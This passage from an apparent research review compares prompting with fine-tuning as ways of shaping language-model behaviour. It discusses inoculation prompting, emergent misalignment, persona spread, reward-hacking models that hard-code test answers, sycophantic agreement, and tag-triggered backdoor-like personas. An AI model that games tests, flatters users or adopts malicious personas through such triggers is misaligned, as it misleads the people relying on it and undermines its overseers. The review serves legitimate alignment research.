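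The researchers then prompted a model to write down what followed from each sentence, or from a document read alongside the whole dataset, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set generalised better on every kind of test in the connected dataset. The added sentences only stated consequences of facts already in the data, so the weights can evidently hold the reversed facts, but ordinary fine-tuning often fails to put them there. In this case prompting complements fine-tuning by deriving the consequences that training then stores.

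Splitting the enlarged documents into separate sentences for training also helped. The researchers suggest that when a document states the same fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the second. If they are right, the text around a training example can change how much the model learns from that example.

Prompting's advantage has limits. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrity names in the reversal-curse data with nonsense, prompting worked much worse. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers tested only Google's models, though others had documented the reversal curse itself in several models.

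In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also taught the model an invented operation on formulas. It turns 35ˣ · sin(*x*), for example, into sin(*x*) · 35ˣ + *x*³⁵ · meep(*x*), where "meep" is a made-up function. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. With eight training examples, fine-tuning worked better if each answer began by identifying the types of formula involved. The researchers also tried adding random statements about mathematics, partly to check whether the benefit came from shifting the model towards a mathematical persona. These statements did not have the same effect, so such a shift was not enough for this skill.

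### Learning an invented grammar

Earlier comparisons reached conflicting conclusions. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, used the same models and number of examples for both methods, and found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of data, contrary to a common belief. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that many other studies were unfair to one of the methods. Some used different models or amounts of data for the two methods, and others stopped fine-tuning after one to five passes through the data. In their experiments, the median number of passes needed for the best result was 7.5 for the Llama 2 family and 37 for Llama 3.

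The researchers made up their own formal languages, which are sets of strings produced by fixed rules. In one, a rule replaced a symbol with either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and higher rules arranged such blocks into longer strings. The researchers gave 18 base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, strings from a language and no instructions. They either fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the strings or put the same strings in its prompt. They used between 1 and 1,024 strings, or fewer if a model's prompt could not hold that many.

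Ghosh and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to correct strings and to versions containing a single error. The probability of correct strings alone would not be a fair measure, because a prompted model also has other strings in its input. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen correct string a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

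With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied far more, with model family averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral when the prompt had up to 32 strings. Given the same strings, most models did better with fine-tuning than with prompting, and the gap grew with more strings. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in only a few models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

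The lead disappeared when the test language differed from the training language. Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the rules, for example by turning "1 2 3" into "1 3 2". Prompting and fine-tuning performed about equally on these altered languages, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

To compare inductive biases, the researchers checked whether the same strings were easy or hard to predict for the prompted and fine-tuned versions of a model. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They infer that prompting and fine-tuning become less alike as each learns the language better. The correlation may instead have fallen because the two became unequal in skill. With many examples, fine-tuning was close to perfect while prompting usually was not, and different strings would be hard for a good learner and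 a mediocre one even if they had the same biases. A comparison at equal AUC would be more informative.

### Where the experiments agree

Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting usually generalised better, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better to new strings from the same language, and Confavreux and colleagues found little difference in accuracy. These results conflict only if "generalising" means the same thing in each study. Reversing a fact takes a step of reasoning, which is easier when the fact is in the prompt. Learning a grammar means finding regularities across hundreds of strings, and fine-tuning can go over them many times. Repeating the strings in a prompt made performance worse because it left less room for new strings.

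Disagreement remains over unfamiliar data. Ghosh and colleagues also tried MNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, and fine-tuning did better than prompting on both familiar and unfamiliar genres of text. They suspect that some models had seen the test data in pretraining, and they doubt that changing the genre changes the task. Both criticisms are reasonable, but alignment training also uses natural language and has the same problems, so results from invented languages may not predict its effects any better than MNLI results do.

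The studies agree more closely on what prompting depends on. The prompted model in the number task fell back on comparing numbers. Prompted models did worse on the same grammar when Ghosh and colleagues wrote it in tokens that are rare in pretraining text, but the choice of tokens affected fine-tuning much less. Prompting also worked less well when nonsense replaced the names of celebrities. These results suggest that learning from a prompt relies more on familiar material than fine-tuning does. This difference is better evidence for two kinds of learning than accuracy rankings, which change with the task and the model.

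### From invented tasks to alignment

*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between recognising a task that a model already knows and learning a new one from the examples. A persona prompt mostly calls for recognition, because every large model has been trained on text about cautious, rude and dishonest people. No model already has a rule for arbitrary labels such as Baz and Rud, so it has to learn one. If alignment training also draws on traits that the model already represents, differences between how models learn arbitrary rules from prompts and from fine-tuning may not apply to it.

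Fine-tuning can make a simple change to a model when the model already has the relevant concept. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in a range of situations, without labelling the options. Afterwards, the model could identify itself as risky or safe. Training a LoRA adapter on a single layer was enough to produce this result. Although the adapter could have changed each token's activations differently, its changes lay almost entirely along one direction, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the model trained to be safe, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". A single steering vector, trained in place of the adapter, worked just as well.

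This looks very different from the collapse in the number task, and more like something a prompt could do. But the researchers did not check whether a prompt asking for caution moves activations in the same direction. They made a similar comparison in tasks where the model had to work out what a code name stood for, such as "City 12345" for London. They subtracted the activations for the code name from those for the real name, and the resulting vector also worked well in early layers. It had very little in common with the trained vector, but vectors from separate training runs also differed considerably from one another. Low similarity between a prompt's direction and a trained one is therefore weak evidence of different kinds of learning.

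Results from one fine-tuning set-up may not hold for another. Ghosh and colleagues trained all the weights of base models, while many alignment experiments use LoRA on models that developers have already tuned. Alignment training may also use preferences or rewards instead of example answers. The context of the training examples matters too. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), each of 120 fine-tuned models learned one of four behaviours in one of 15 contexts, such as a persona or a system prompt. The behaviour sometimes spread to other contexts, but it tended to spread less when the training context's persona was more similar to the model's default persona. In Qwen3 4B, the correlation between this similarity and how narrowly the behaviour generalised was 0.72.

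Fine-tuning uses gradient descent and prompting does not, but a fine-tuned model can still rely largely on components from pretraining to produce its answers. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) compares Llama 7B with three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking, the task of following what a text says about particular things. The attention heads that performed this task in the original model also performed most of it in Vicuna 7B, a version trained on conversations. The other two versions used the same heads but needed additional components to reach their full performance.

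The same could be true of the number task. The prompted model's activations varied with the numbers, but they must also have carried the label, and the fine-tuned model might carry it along the same direction. Comparing whole activation vectors could easily miss this shared direction. In Tang and colleagues' experiment on word relations, about 70 of 4,096 dimensions were enough to carry most of a task's effect.

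The case that prompting and fine-tuning are different kinds of learning is therefore strongest where alignment training teaches something arbitrary, such as a company's refund rules or the exact boundary between requests to accept and refuse. If a developer previewed such training by putting sample data in a prompt, the model might follow the order of the examples or fall back on a more familiar rule. Training on the same data would not have either effect.

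Apart from experiments on how bad behaviour spreads from narrow examples, the closest comparison to alignment is the instruction-following experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Fine-tuning on a set of examples improved second-turn answers, while putting the same examples in the prompt made them worse. The researchers suspect that the prompted models followed the style of the examples too closely. If so, the models made the same kind of mistake as continuing an alternating list of labels, in a task where they had already learned what a helpful answer looks like.

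## The view that training decides what prompts can do, and prompts decide what training teaches

In practice, prompting and training affect each other, though the three views so far compare them as if each acted alone. Training determines how a model behaves without instructions and how far an instruction can change that behavior. A prompt present during training also affects what the model learns from the examples. On this fourth view, the two methods are complementary, and a test of either one alone will miss part of what it does.

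### How training limits what a prompt can do

In their work on the Persona Hierarchy Model, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. They then tested the original and the fine-tuned model in three ways: with no system prompt, with a safety prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, and with a malicious prompt that told it to accept everything. The model accepted these percentages of harmful requests:

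| System prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Safety | 0 | 26.2 |
| Malicious | 76.1 | 100 |

The safety prompt removed most but not all of the trained behaviour, and the malicious prompt could not make the original model accept everything. The researchers infer that a default character still influences the model when a prompt asks for a different one. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that training and the prompt each shift the log-odds of accepting by a fixed amount. The table can't rule this out, because four of its six values are 0 or 100, where log-odds are infinite.

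Training on an unrelated task can also weaken a model's response to persona prompts. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. They first compared released models by prompting them to solve maths problems as a kindergartener. A judge model found Llama 3.1 8B more childlike than the much larger Qwen3 32B in 50.2 per cent of comparisons and less childlike in 33.0 per cent. Qwen's training included this kind of reinforcement learning and Llama's did not, but the two models differ in many other ways.

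In a more informative, controlled experiment, researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same school maths problems by different methods. They measured how well each copy stayed in character in a role-playing test, and how accurately it solved harder maths problems under 16 personas. They then divided its lowest accuracy by its highest to get a stability score, where 1 means the persona made no difference.

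| Training | Role-play consistency | Stability across personas | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 0.619 | 42.5% |
| SFT on worked solutions | 2.53 | 0.805 | 34.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.06 | 0.675 | 46.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with personas in the prompts | 3.41 | 0.818 | 47.1% |

Reinforcement learning reduced role-play consistency only slightly, and SFT reduced it much more. So the results are better evidence that narrow training in general harms role-play than that reinforcement learning has a special effect.

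Oh and colleagues explain the effect of reinforcement learning as a filter on styles. A persona prompt makes some styles of answer more likely, and training then favours the styles that tend to produce correct answers:

P_after(*s*) ∝ P_before(*s*) × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(*s*)]

Here *s* is a style, μ(*s*) is the chance of a correct answer in that style, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the bracket equals 1 + 20μ. A plain style that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 19, and a childlike style that is right 20 per cent of the time gets a weight of 5. If a prompt made the childlike style 70 per cent likely before training, the same prompt would make it 38 per cent likely afterwards.

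The equation does not explain the last row of the table. Training with personas in the prompts should still favour whichever styles give correct answers, yet it made the model better at staying in character. Perhaps the model also learned to respond more to persona prompts in general. The last two rows used the same problems and reward, and differed only in the prompts used during training.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

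Inoculation prompting makes deliberate use of this influence. Two teams introduced it in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. The method has four steps:

1. Collect training examples that show a trait the developer wants together with one the developer does not want.
2. Add an instruction to each example that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples in the usual way.
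4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

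The method also worked against emergent misalignment. The team used three datasets that make a model broadly malicious: insecure code, answers that exploit how they are graded, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost completely prevented the broader malice with all three. The models still learned the narrow habits, including writing insecure code.

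In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on smaller open models and checked whether the models still learned the skills in the data. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions that asked for this cheating, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every program in the training data was hard-coded. It had presumably learned to write working Python and follow the format without learning to cheat.

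In another experiment, Gemma 2B was trained on conversations in which a user proposed the right answer to a maths problem and the assistant praised the user. Ordinary training made the model agree with wrong answers too. Telling it during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this false agreement. Telling it to praise the user reduced the amount of praise, but usually not the false agreement, so each instruction mainly reduced the behaviour it asked for. Just changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the first instruction much less effective.

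### Why there is less left to learn

Both teams propose that the instruction already produces the unwanted trait, so the examples give the model less reason to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a subtraction. If *q* is the probability of an answer that training aims for, *p*₀ its probability without the instruction and *p*ₛ its probability with it, then, leaving out constants, the amount left to learn is:

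log(*q*/*p*₀) − log(*p*ₛ/*p*₀) = log(*q*/*p*ₛ)

Suppose a model would give an abusive reply 1 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent of the replies in its training data are abusive. Ordinary training has to make an abusive reply 50 times as likely. If an instruction to be abusive has already raised the probability to 40 per cent, training has to multiply it by only 1.25.

This predicts that instructions which elicit a trait more strongly before training should protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.90 for a false pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for abusive replies on Reddit, and 0.57 for both false agreement and cheating by the model Mixtral. But their instructions protected Qwen 2 from learning to cheat even though none of them made it cheat before training. One possible reason is that the equation depends on the probability of cheating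 answers, which an instruction can raise a great deal without the model writing any such answers in a test.

In a further supporting experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer in Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" now protected the model against learning Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, though it had not done so before the first round. "You are Alice" gave weaker protection against capitals. The first round of training thus determined what "You are Bob" could elicit, and that prompt then changed what the second round taught.

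Wichers and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the effect:

change in the model's default = *k* × (level in the training data − level the instruction produced before training)

The factor *k* is the share of training's effect that remains when the instruction is absent. Suppose judges rate a model's answers 20 out of 100 for brevity, the training answers rate 80, and *k* is 1. Training without an instruction raises the model's rating to 80. If an instruction already raises the rating to 70 during training, training adds only 10, and the model rates 30 once the instruction is removed. If the instruction raises the rating to 90, training makes the answers longer, and the model rates 10 without the instruction, which is lower than before training.

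In tests on GPT-4.1 mini covering 32 combinations of traits, data and instructions, *k* was consistently close to 1, and a little lower when the effects were large. The formula also predicts a side effect that the researchers observed. When the data were both empathetic and playful, instructing the model to be playful stopped it from learning empathy as well as playfulness, because playful answers already tended to be empathetic.

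Another theory is that the instruction works by giving permission. If the model was asked to cheat, it is obeying when it cheats, so it learns nothing bad about itself. A member of one of the research projects wrote in the discussion of the online post *Inoculation prompting* that this was the original theory. The member now thinks the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a character who cheats.

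Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Inoculation Adapters* that permission is not required. They replaced the instruction with a LoRA adapter trained to produce the unwanted trait. They kept the adapter attached but frozen during training, then removed it. Across nine set-ups, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly on average than instructions did, but it also preserved less of the wanted ones, and the margins of error were wide. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect. The trained adapter also worked for a cipher that the model did not know and that no instruction could elicit. Since an adapter contains no request, the important condition seems to be that a prompt or a temporary change in the weights already produces the trait during training.

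### When the trait becomes tied to the prompt

Inoculation could also work by teaching the model to show a trait only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven set-ups. In some of them, prompts unrelated to either the wanted or the unwanted trait also suppressed what the model learned. A fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed both traits. Using thousands of rewordings instead restored much of the wanted trait, but usually weakened the protection against the unwanted one. They conclude that part of the reported benefit comes from the mismatch between training and test prompts, though the proportion varies by set-up and they could not determine it. They ran each condition only once.

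Other experiments suggest that a mismatch is rarely enough. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on malicious answers. Training with random prompts produced 97 per cent as much malice as ordinary training, and training with neutral prompts produced 95 per cent. A small set of prompts asking for malice reduced it to about a third. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice with a system prompt that gave an arbitrary session number. The model then gave misaligned answers to 57.1 per cent of general questions with that prompt and 48.8 per cent on average with other prompts, so the number hardly confined the behaviour.

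*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection remains even when the inoculation prompt is present during the test. If the model had only tied the behaviour to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have fully restored the behaviour. The paper also reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from around 7 per cent to 0.2–0.3 per cent, both in models with alignment-focused pretraining and in one without it. Its threshold for treating effects as equivalent is a difference of up to 3 percentage points, which is generous when the whole effect is about 7 points.

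Inoculated models can still become misaligned when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. Riché and colleagues found that models inoculated with a prompt about malice could become misaligned again when a system prompt copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or even negated it, as in "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with a special quarantine token. Prompts that hinted at quarantine raised misalignment only after fine-tuning on risky advice, so the fine-tuning had created a connection between the cue and the behaviour.

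Some newer methods try to prevent users from using the connection. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains an invented token to stand for the unwanted trait, uses it as the whole inoculation prompt, and deletes it from the model before release so that nobody can type it. One version of the method in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) ties the inoculation prompt to a password and trains the model on clean examples with wrong passwords.

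Suppressing a trait does not teach a model the opposite trait. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of the maths task, inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. This is to be expected if the training conversations resemble those in the original task, where the user was always right, so the assistant never had to correct anyone.

Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. Riché and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation led to a 75 to 90 per cent reduction in the emergent misalignment that followed from cheating. Zhao and colleagues instead measured the rate of cheating itself, which inoculation lowered from 41.8 to 23.3 per cent without a system prompt, with large differences between runs, and only from 49.8 to 42.7 per cent with a programmer prompt. Inoculation is also harder in reinforcement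 learning because the model writes its own training answers. An instruction to cheat can lead it to try cheating more often, which the scoring system then rewards.

### How far a behaviour spreads from its training prompt

Inoculation keeps a behaviour from spreading beyond the prompt. Zhao and colleagues used the 120 fine-tuned models mentioned earlier to study more generally what determines whether a behaviour spreads. Each was a version of Qwen3 4B or Llama 3.1 8B trained to mention goblins, reason briefly, agree with users' wrong answers or cheat on coding tests. The training prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to one about a being made by alchemists.

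For each trained model, they calculated narrowness, which is how often the behaviour appeared under its training prompt minus how often it appeared on average under other prompts. They also measured each prompt's distance from the default persona before fine-tuning, by comparing the model's average activations over 10,000 web texts with the prompt and without a system prompt. The behaviour tended to be narrower when the training prompt was farther from the default persona, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The experiments measured distance, although the paper's abstract describes the measure as similarity, which would reverse the finding.

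The Persona Hierarchy Model explains this with a default persona that influences the model under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads widely. Training under a more distant prompt mostly changes something specific to that prompt.

Activation patching gave this view some support. The researchers replaced activations in a trained model with those of the untrained model, either at the tokens of the system prompt or at the assistant header, a fixed set of tokens that marks the start of the model's turn in every conversation. Patching the system prompt removed more of the trained behaviour than patching the header did in models where that behaviour stayed narrow, but the header patch had more effect in models where it had spread. For instance, in the model trained to cheat as a helpful assistant, patching the header at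 one middle layer reduced cheating from 72 to 46 per cent.

Earlier training also affected later spread. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it to do so again under another prompt:

| Training | Goblins under the second prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second round only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
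| Both rounds | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second round seems to have spread far more when it followed the first, but its effect on the other prompts may have been similar in both cases, because the same shift in log-odds that raises 46.4 per cent to 68.0 would raise 0.16 per cent to only about 0.4. A comparison across behaviours is more convincing. After training on goblins, the narrowness of false agreement fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, although the first round had not taught the model to agree with anyone.

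The researchers also used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they later taught it to cheat under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without this first stage. Aligning the mentor with three other personas reduced narrowness less, to between 7.4 and 11.6 points. This supports a special role for the default, but the first stage had also taught the model to treat the mentor prompt much like no prompt, so a behaviour learned under one would be expected to appear under the other.

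ChatGPT's goblin habit, described earlier, is a case of such spread in a commercial product. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The reward behind the habit favoured answers that mentioned goblins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked. Some of the model's own answers then became SFT data, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4, although it launched without the Nerdy personality.

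Zhao and colleagues' mentor prompt closely follows the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, but the goblin habit trained under it mostly stayed confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. Distance from the default therefore can't fully explain what happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the personality with reinforcement learning rather than SFT, and its reuse of model-written answers could have spread the habit to other prompts.

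### One variable with two inputs

Much of this evidence fits the single shared variable described earlier, with the prompt and the trained default each adding to the log-odds of a trait, so it does not require two mechanisms. A strong default would then limit what a prompt can do, because the prompt would have to shift the log-odds further. Oh and colleagues' filter has the same form, since it multiplies a factor from the prompt by a factor from training, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

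The same variable can explain inoculation. The prompt supplies part of the total that the training examples require, so the weights supply less. A value of *k* close to 1 means that training changed the model by about the same amount with and without the instruction, as it would if the two contributions added up. The prompt and the training would then be complementary while the model is learning but have independent effects afterwards.

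OpenAI's data on goblin mentions also fit this view. Responses with the Nerdy prompt contained about 80 times as many mentions on average as other responses, calculated from OpenAI's figures. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This would be expected if training added a fixed amount to the log-odds of a mention, because for rare behaviours such an addition multiplies the rate by about the same factor whatever the starting rate.

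A fixed sum cannot explain cases where training gave a prompt a new meaning. In the earlier notation, a change in the default belongs to Δ*Wx*. The connections that training created for "You are Bob" and for the quarantine cues belong to Δ*W*Δ*x*, the term that requires both training and the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also shifted some of training's effect from Δ*Wx* to Δ*W*Δ*x* by penalising changes to the model's behaviour without a system prompt. When goblins were taught under a "helpful assistant" prompt, this penalty reduced the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60 per cent.

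This still does not establish that the model has two separate variables for the trait. The patching results show that narrow and broad behaviours depend on activations at different tokens, but information from both sets of tokens has to reach the answer, and it could set the same variable on the way. Patching the later computation, after this information has been combined, would be a better test.

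Grant and colleagues' results do count against one simple candidate for that variable, the persona vector for malice. They compared inoculation prompts with steering towards malice during training. Both methods reduced how much malice the model learned, and by similar amounts. Without either, training pushed the model's activations further along the persona vector. Steering reversed that push, while the prompts reduced it nearly to zero. When they removed the part of the training signal that pushed activations along this vector, steering became less effective, but the prompts worked as well as before.

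The two methods also differed in a model that was already malicious. Continued training with steering left it 61.0 points less malicious than ordinary training did, while a set of three prompts made a difference of only 0.7 points. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better in a milder case, reducing malice by 8.7 points from 34.3. If a prompt and a steering vector only raised the same variable, they should have been interchangeable once matched for strength. The researchers matched them by how much each interfered with learning a harmless habit of writing in capitals, so they may not have been equally strong on malice. Even so, a prompt asking for malice probably changes more than the one direction that researchers extract from it.

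## Whether narrow examples spread in the same way from a prompt as from training

A model that learns a narrow behavior often changes in other ways too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

Side effects like this can help show whether prompts and training act through a shared variable. Suppose training on bad car advice raises a variable for malice, which then affects every answer. If the same examples raise that variable in a prompt, the prompted model should also suggest the robbery. It shouldn't if the prompt only leads it to copy a pattern of answers about cars.

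A fair comparison also needs two models that show the habit equally strongly, because a model that has barely picked up a habit will have few side effects whatever the mechanism. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a way to allow for this. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared in that domain and in others. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to a single line:

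Φ⁻¹(*p*_new) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained)

Here *p*_trained is the rate of the trait in the training domain and *p*_new is its rate in the other domain. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches out rates near 0 and 100 per cent much as log-odds do. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would give them to 31 per cent of questions about home repairs. If the rate for medical questions were 90 per cent, the rate for home repairs would be 61 per cent.

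The line was much the same for most models, learning rates and lengths of training. We could therefore test whether a prompted model also falls on it, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not test examples in prompts. Even if a prompted model fell well off the line, its mechanism might not be different, because the line also depends on which layers are trained. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

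### Bad examples in training

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues reproduced this and found that training on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law and personal finance, had a stronger effect. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

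The bad answers in these experiments came from a model prompted to write them, so fine-tuning might have passed on a malicious character that the prompt had already evoked, as in context distillation. To check this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers. Rewarding inaccurate answers still made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The selection view would also predict this.

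However, the effect depends heavily on the data and the model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models on three kinds of bad advice, mixed half and half with ordinary conversations. Only one of the six combinations produced much emergent misalignment, at a rate of 18 per cent. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), changing the format of the training data but not its content (for example, rewriting medical advice as computer code) reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

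### Bad examples in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues showed that narrow bad examples in a prompt can cause broad misalignment without any training. They attribute this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructing the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed that the way a prompt presents the examples makes an enormous difference. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports and then asked a question from a set of 64. In one condition, the advice appeared as a series of answers for the model to continue. In the other, the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents. These are the percentages of misaligned answers, averaged over ten different sets of eight examples:

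| Topic of the advice | As answers to continue | As documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3 | 0.8 |

The gap was nearly as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. Human raters who did not know which condition an answer came from found a similar gap.

When Liu and colleagues added a request to continue in the same manner, harmful documents also caused broad misalignment. Safe documents with the same request did not, so misalignment here required both harmful content and a reason to continue it. For some models, the apparent source of the content also made a difference. With this request, 35.2 per cent of Grok 4.1's answers were misaligned when the financial advice appeared as Grok's own earlier answers, but only 1 per cent were misaligned when it appeared as the output of a software tool. The advice affected Gemini's answers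 in both cases.

The failure of the documents is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because the model merely consults them. The closest equivalent of supervised fine-tuning in a prompt is a set of answers for the model to continue.

Even examples to continue had no effect on many models, which is a stronger reason for doubt. In a small test, Liu and colleagues found no misalignment in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Eight examples of financial advice produced no misaligned answers from Qwen 2.5 14B. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on medical and sports advice from the same family of datasets, unsafe answers spread to other domains. The topics and test questions differed between these studies, but the contrast suggests that training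 can make a behavior spread across domains even when the same kind of material in a prompt does not.

The selection view can explain some of this. If safety training has made a harmful character very improbable, eight examples may be too few to bring it out. More examples should then increase misalignment, but in Gemini they seemed to reduce it. With one set of financial examples, misalignment fell from about 40 per cent with two to eight examples to 7.8 per cent with 64, while refusals rose. The longer prompt may have made the pattern easier to recognise as harmful, although Liu and colleagues caution that the particular examples could also explain the drop.

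### Harmless facts about a historical figure

A model prompted with harmful examples may simply continue giving harmful answers. Berczi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using examples that were individually harmless. Their prompts contained up to 32 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, including his birthplace, habits and taste in music, but not his name. Betley and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning on such facts could make a model adopt his identity and some of his views, a kind of spread they call weird generalisation.

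The prompts had a similar effect. As Berczi and colleagues added facts, the proportion of answers in which Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve, reaching half at about six facts. On five unrelated questions, its average alignment score, which a judge model gave out of 100, fell from about 92 to 53. It fell less on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, because many of these, especially the ones about AI and society, had little to do with the character. The researchers mention a score of 20 to 30 for Llama with 32 facts, but don't explain how this fits with the other figures.

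GPT-4.1 adopted the identity in up to about 90 per cent of its answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80, so adopting the identity evidently did not determine how harmful the answers were. Two other open models showed the same general pattern as Llama but needed more facts.

Prompts could evoke other characters too. Facts about US presidents led to answers suited to their eras 40 to 60 per cent of the time. With material about the Terminator and a prompt set in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44 per cent of the time after one example and 70 to 79 per cent after more. Llama, which had been more susceptible to the Hitler facts, reached only about 30 per cent. How easily a prompt evokes a character therefore depends on the combination of model and character.

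Berczi and colleagues also tried to make Llama adopt the character only for certain questions. They marked the biographical facts with a tag and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama then identified itself as Hitler almost every time a question had the tag, and stayed closer to the normal assistant on untagged questions. When they moved the tag to the assistant's answers, the pattern reversed. Fine-tuning can create the same kind of hidden trigger, known as a backdoor.

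They conclude that fine-tuning and examples in a prompt seem to act on the same underlying belief about which persona is speaking. They cite the S-shaped curves, the effect of tags and the way evidence accumulates for and against a persona as support. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives some evidence that such a belief exists inside a prompted model. It used Llama 3.1 8B's activations to estimate the model's belief that it was speaking as a psychopath. The estimate rose from 0.33 to 0.95 as statements by that persona accumulated.

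The S-shaped curve is limited evidence that prompting and training share a mechanism, because both could add steadily to the log-odds while acting on different variables. A better test is whether one can cancel the other's effect.

### Using a prompt to reverse training

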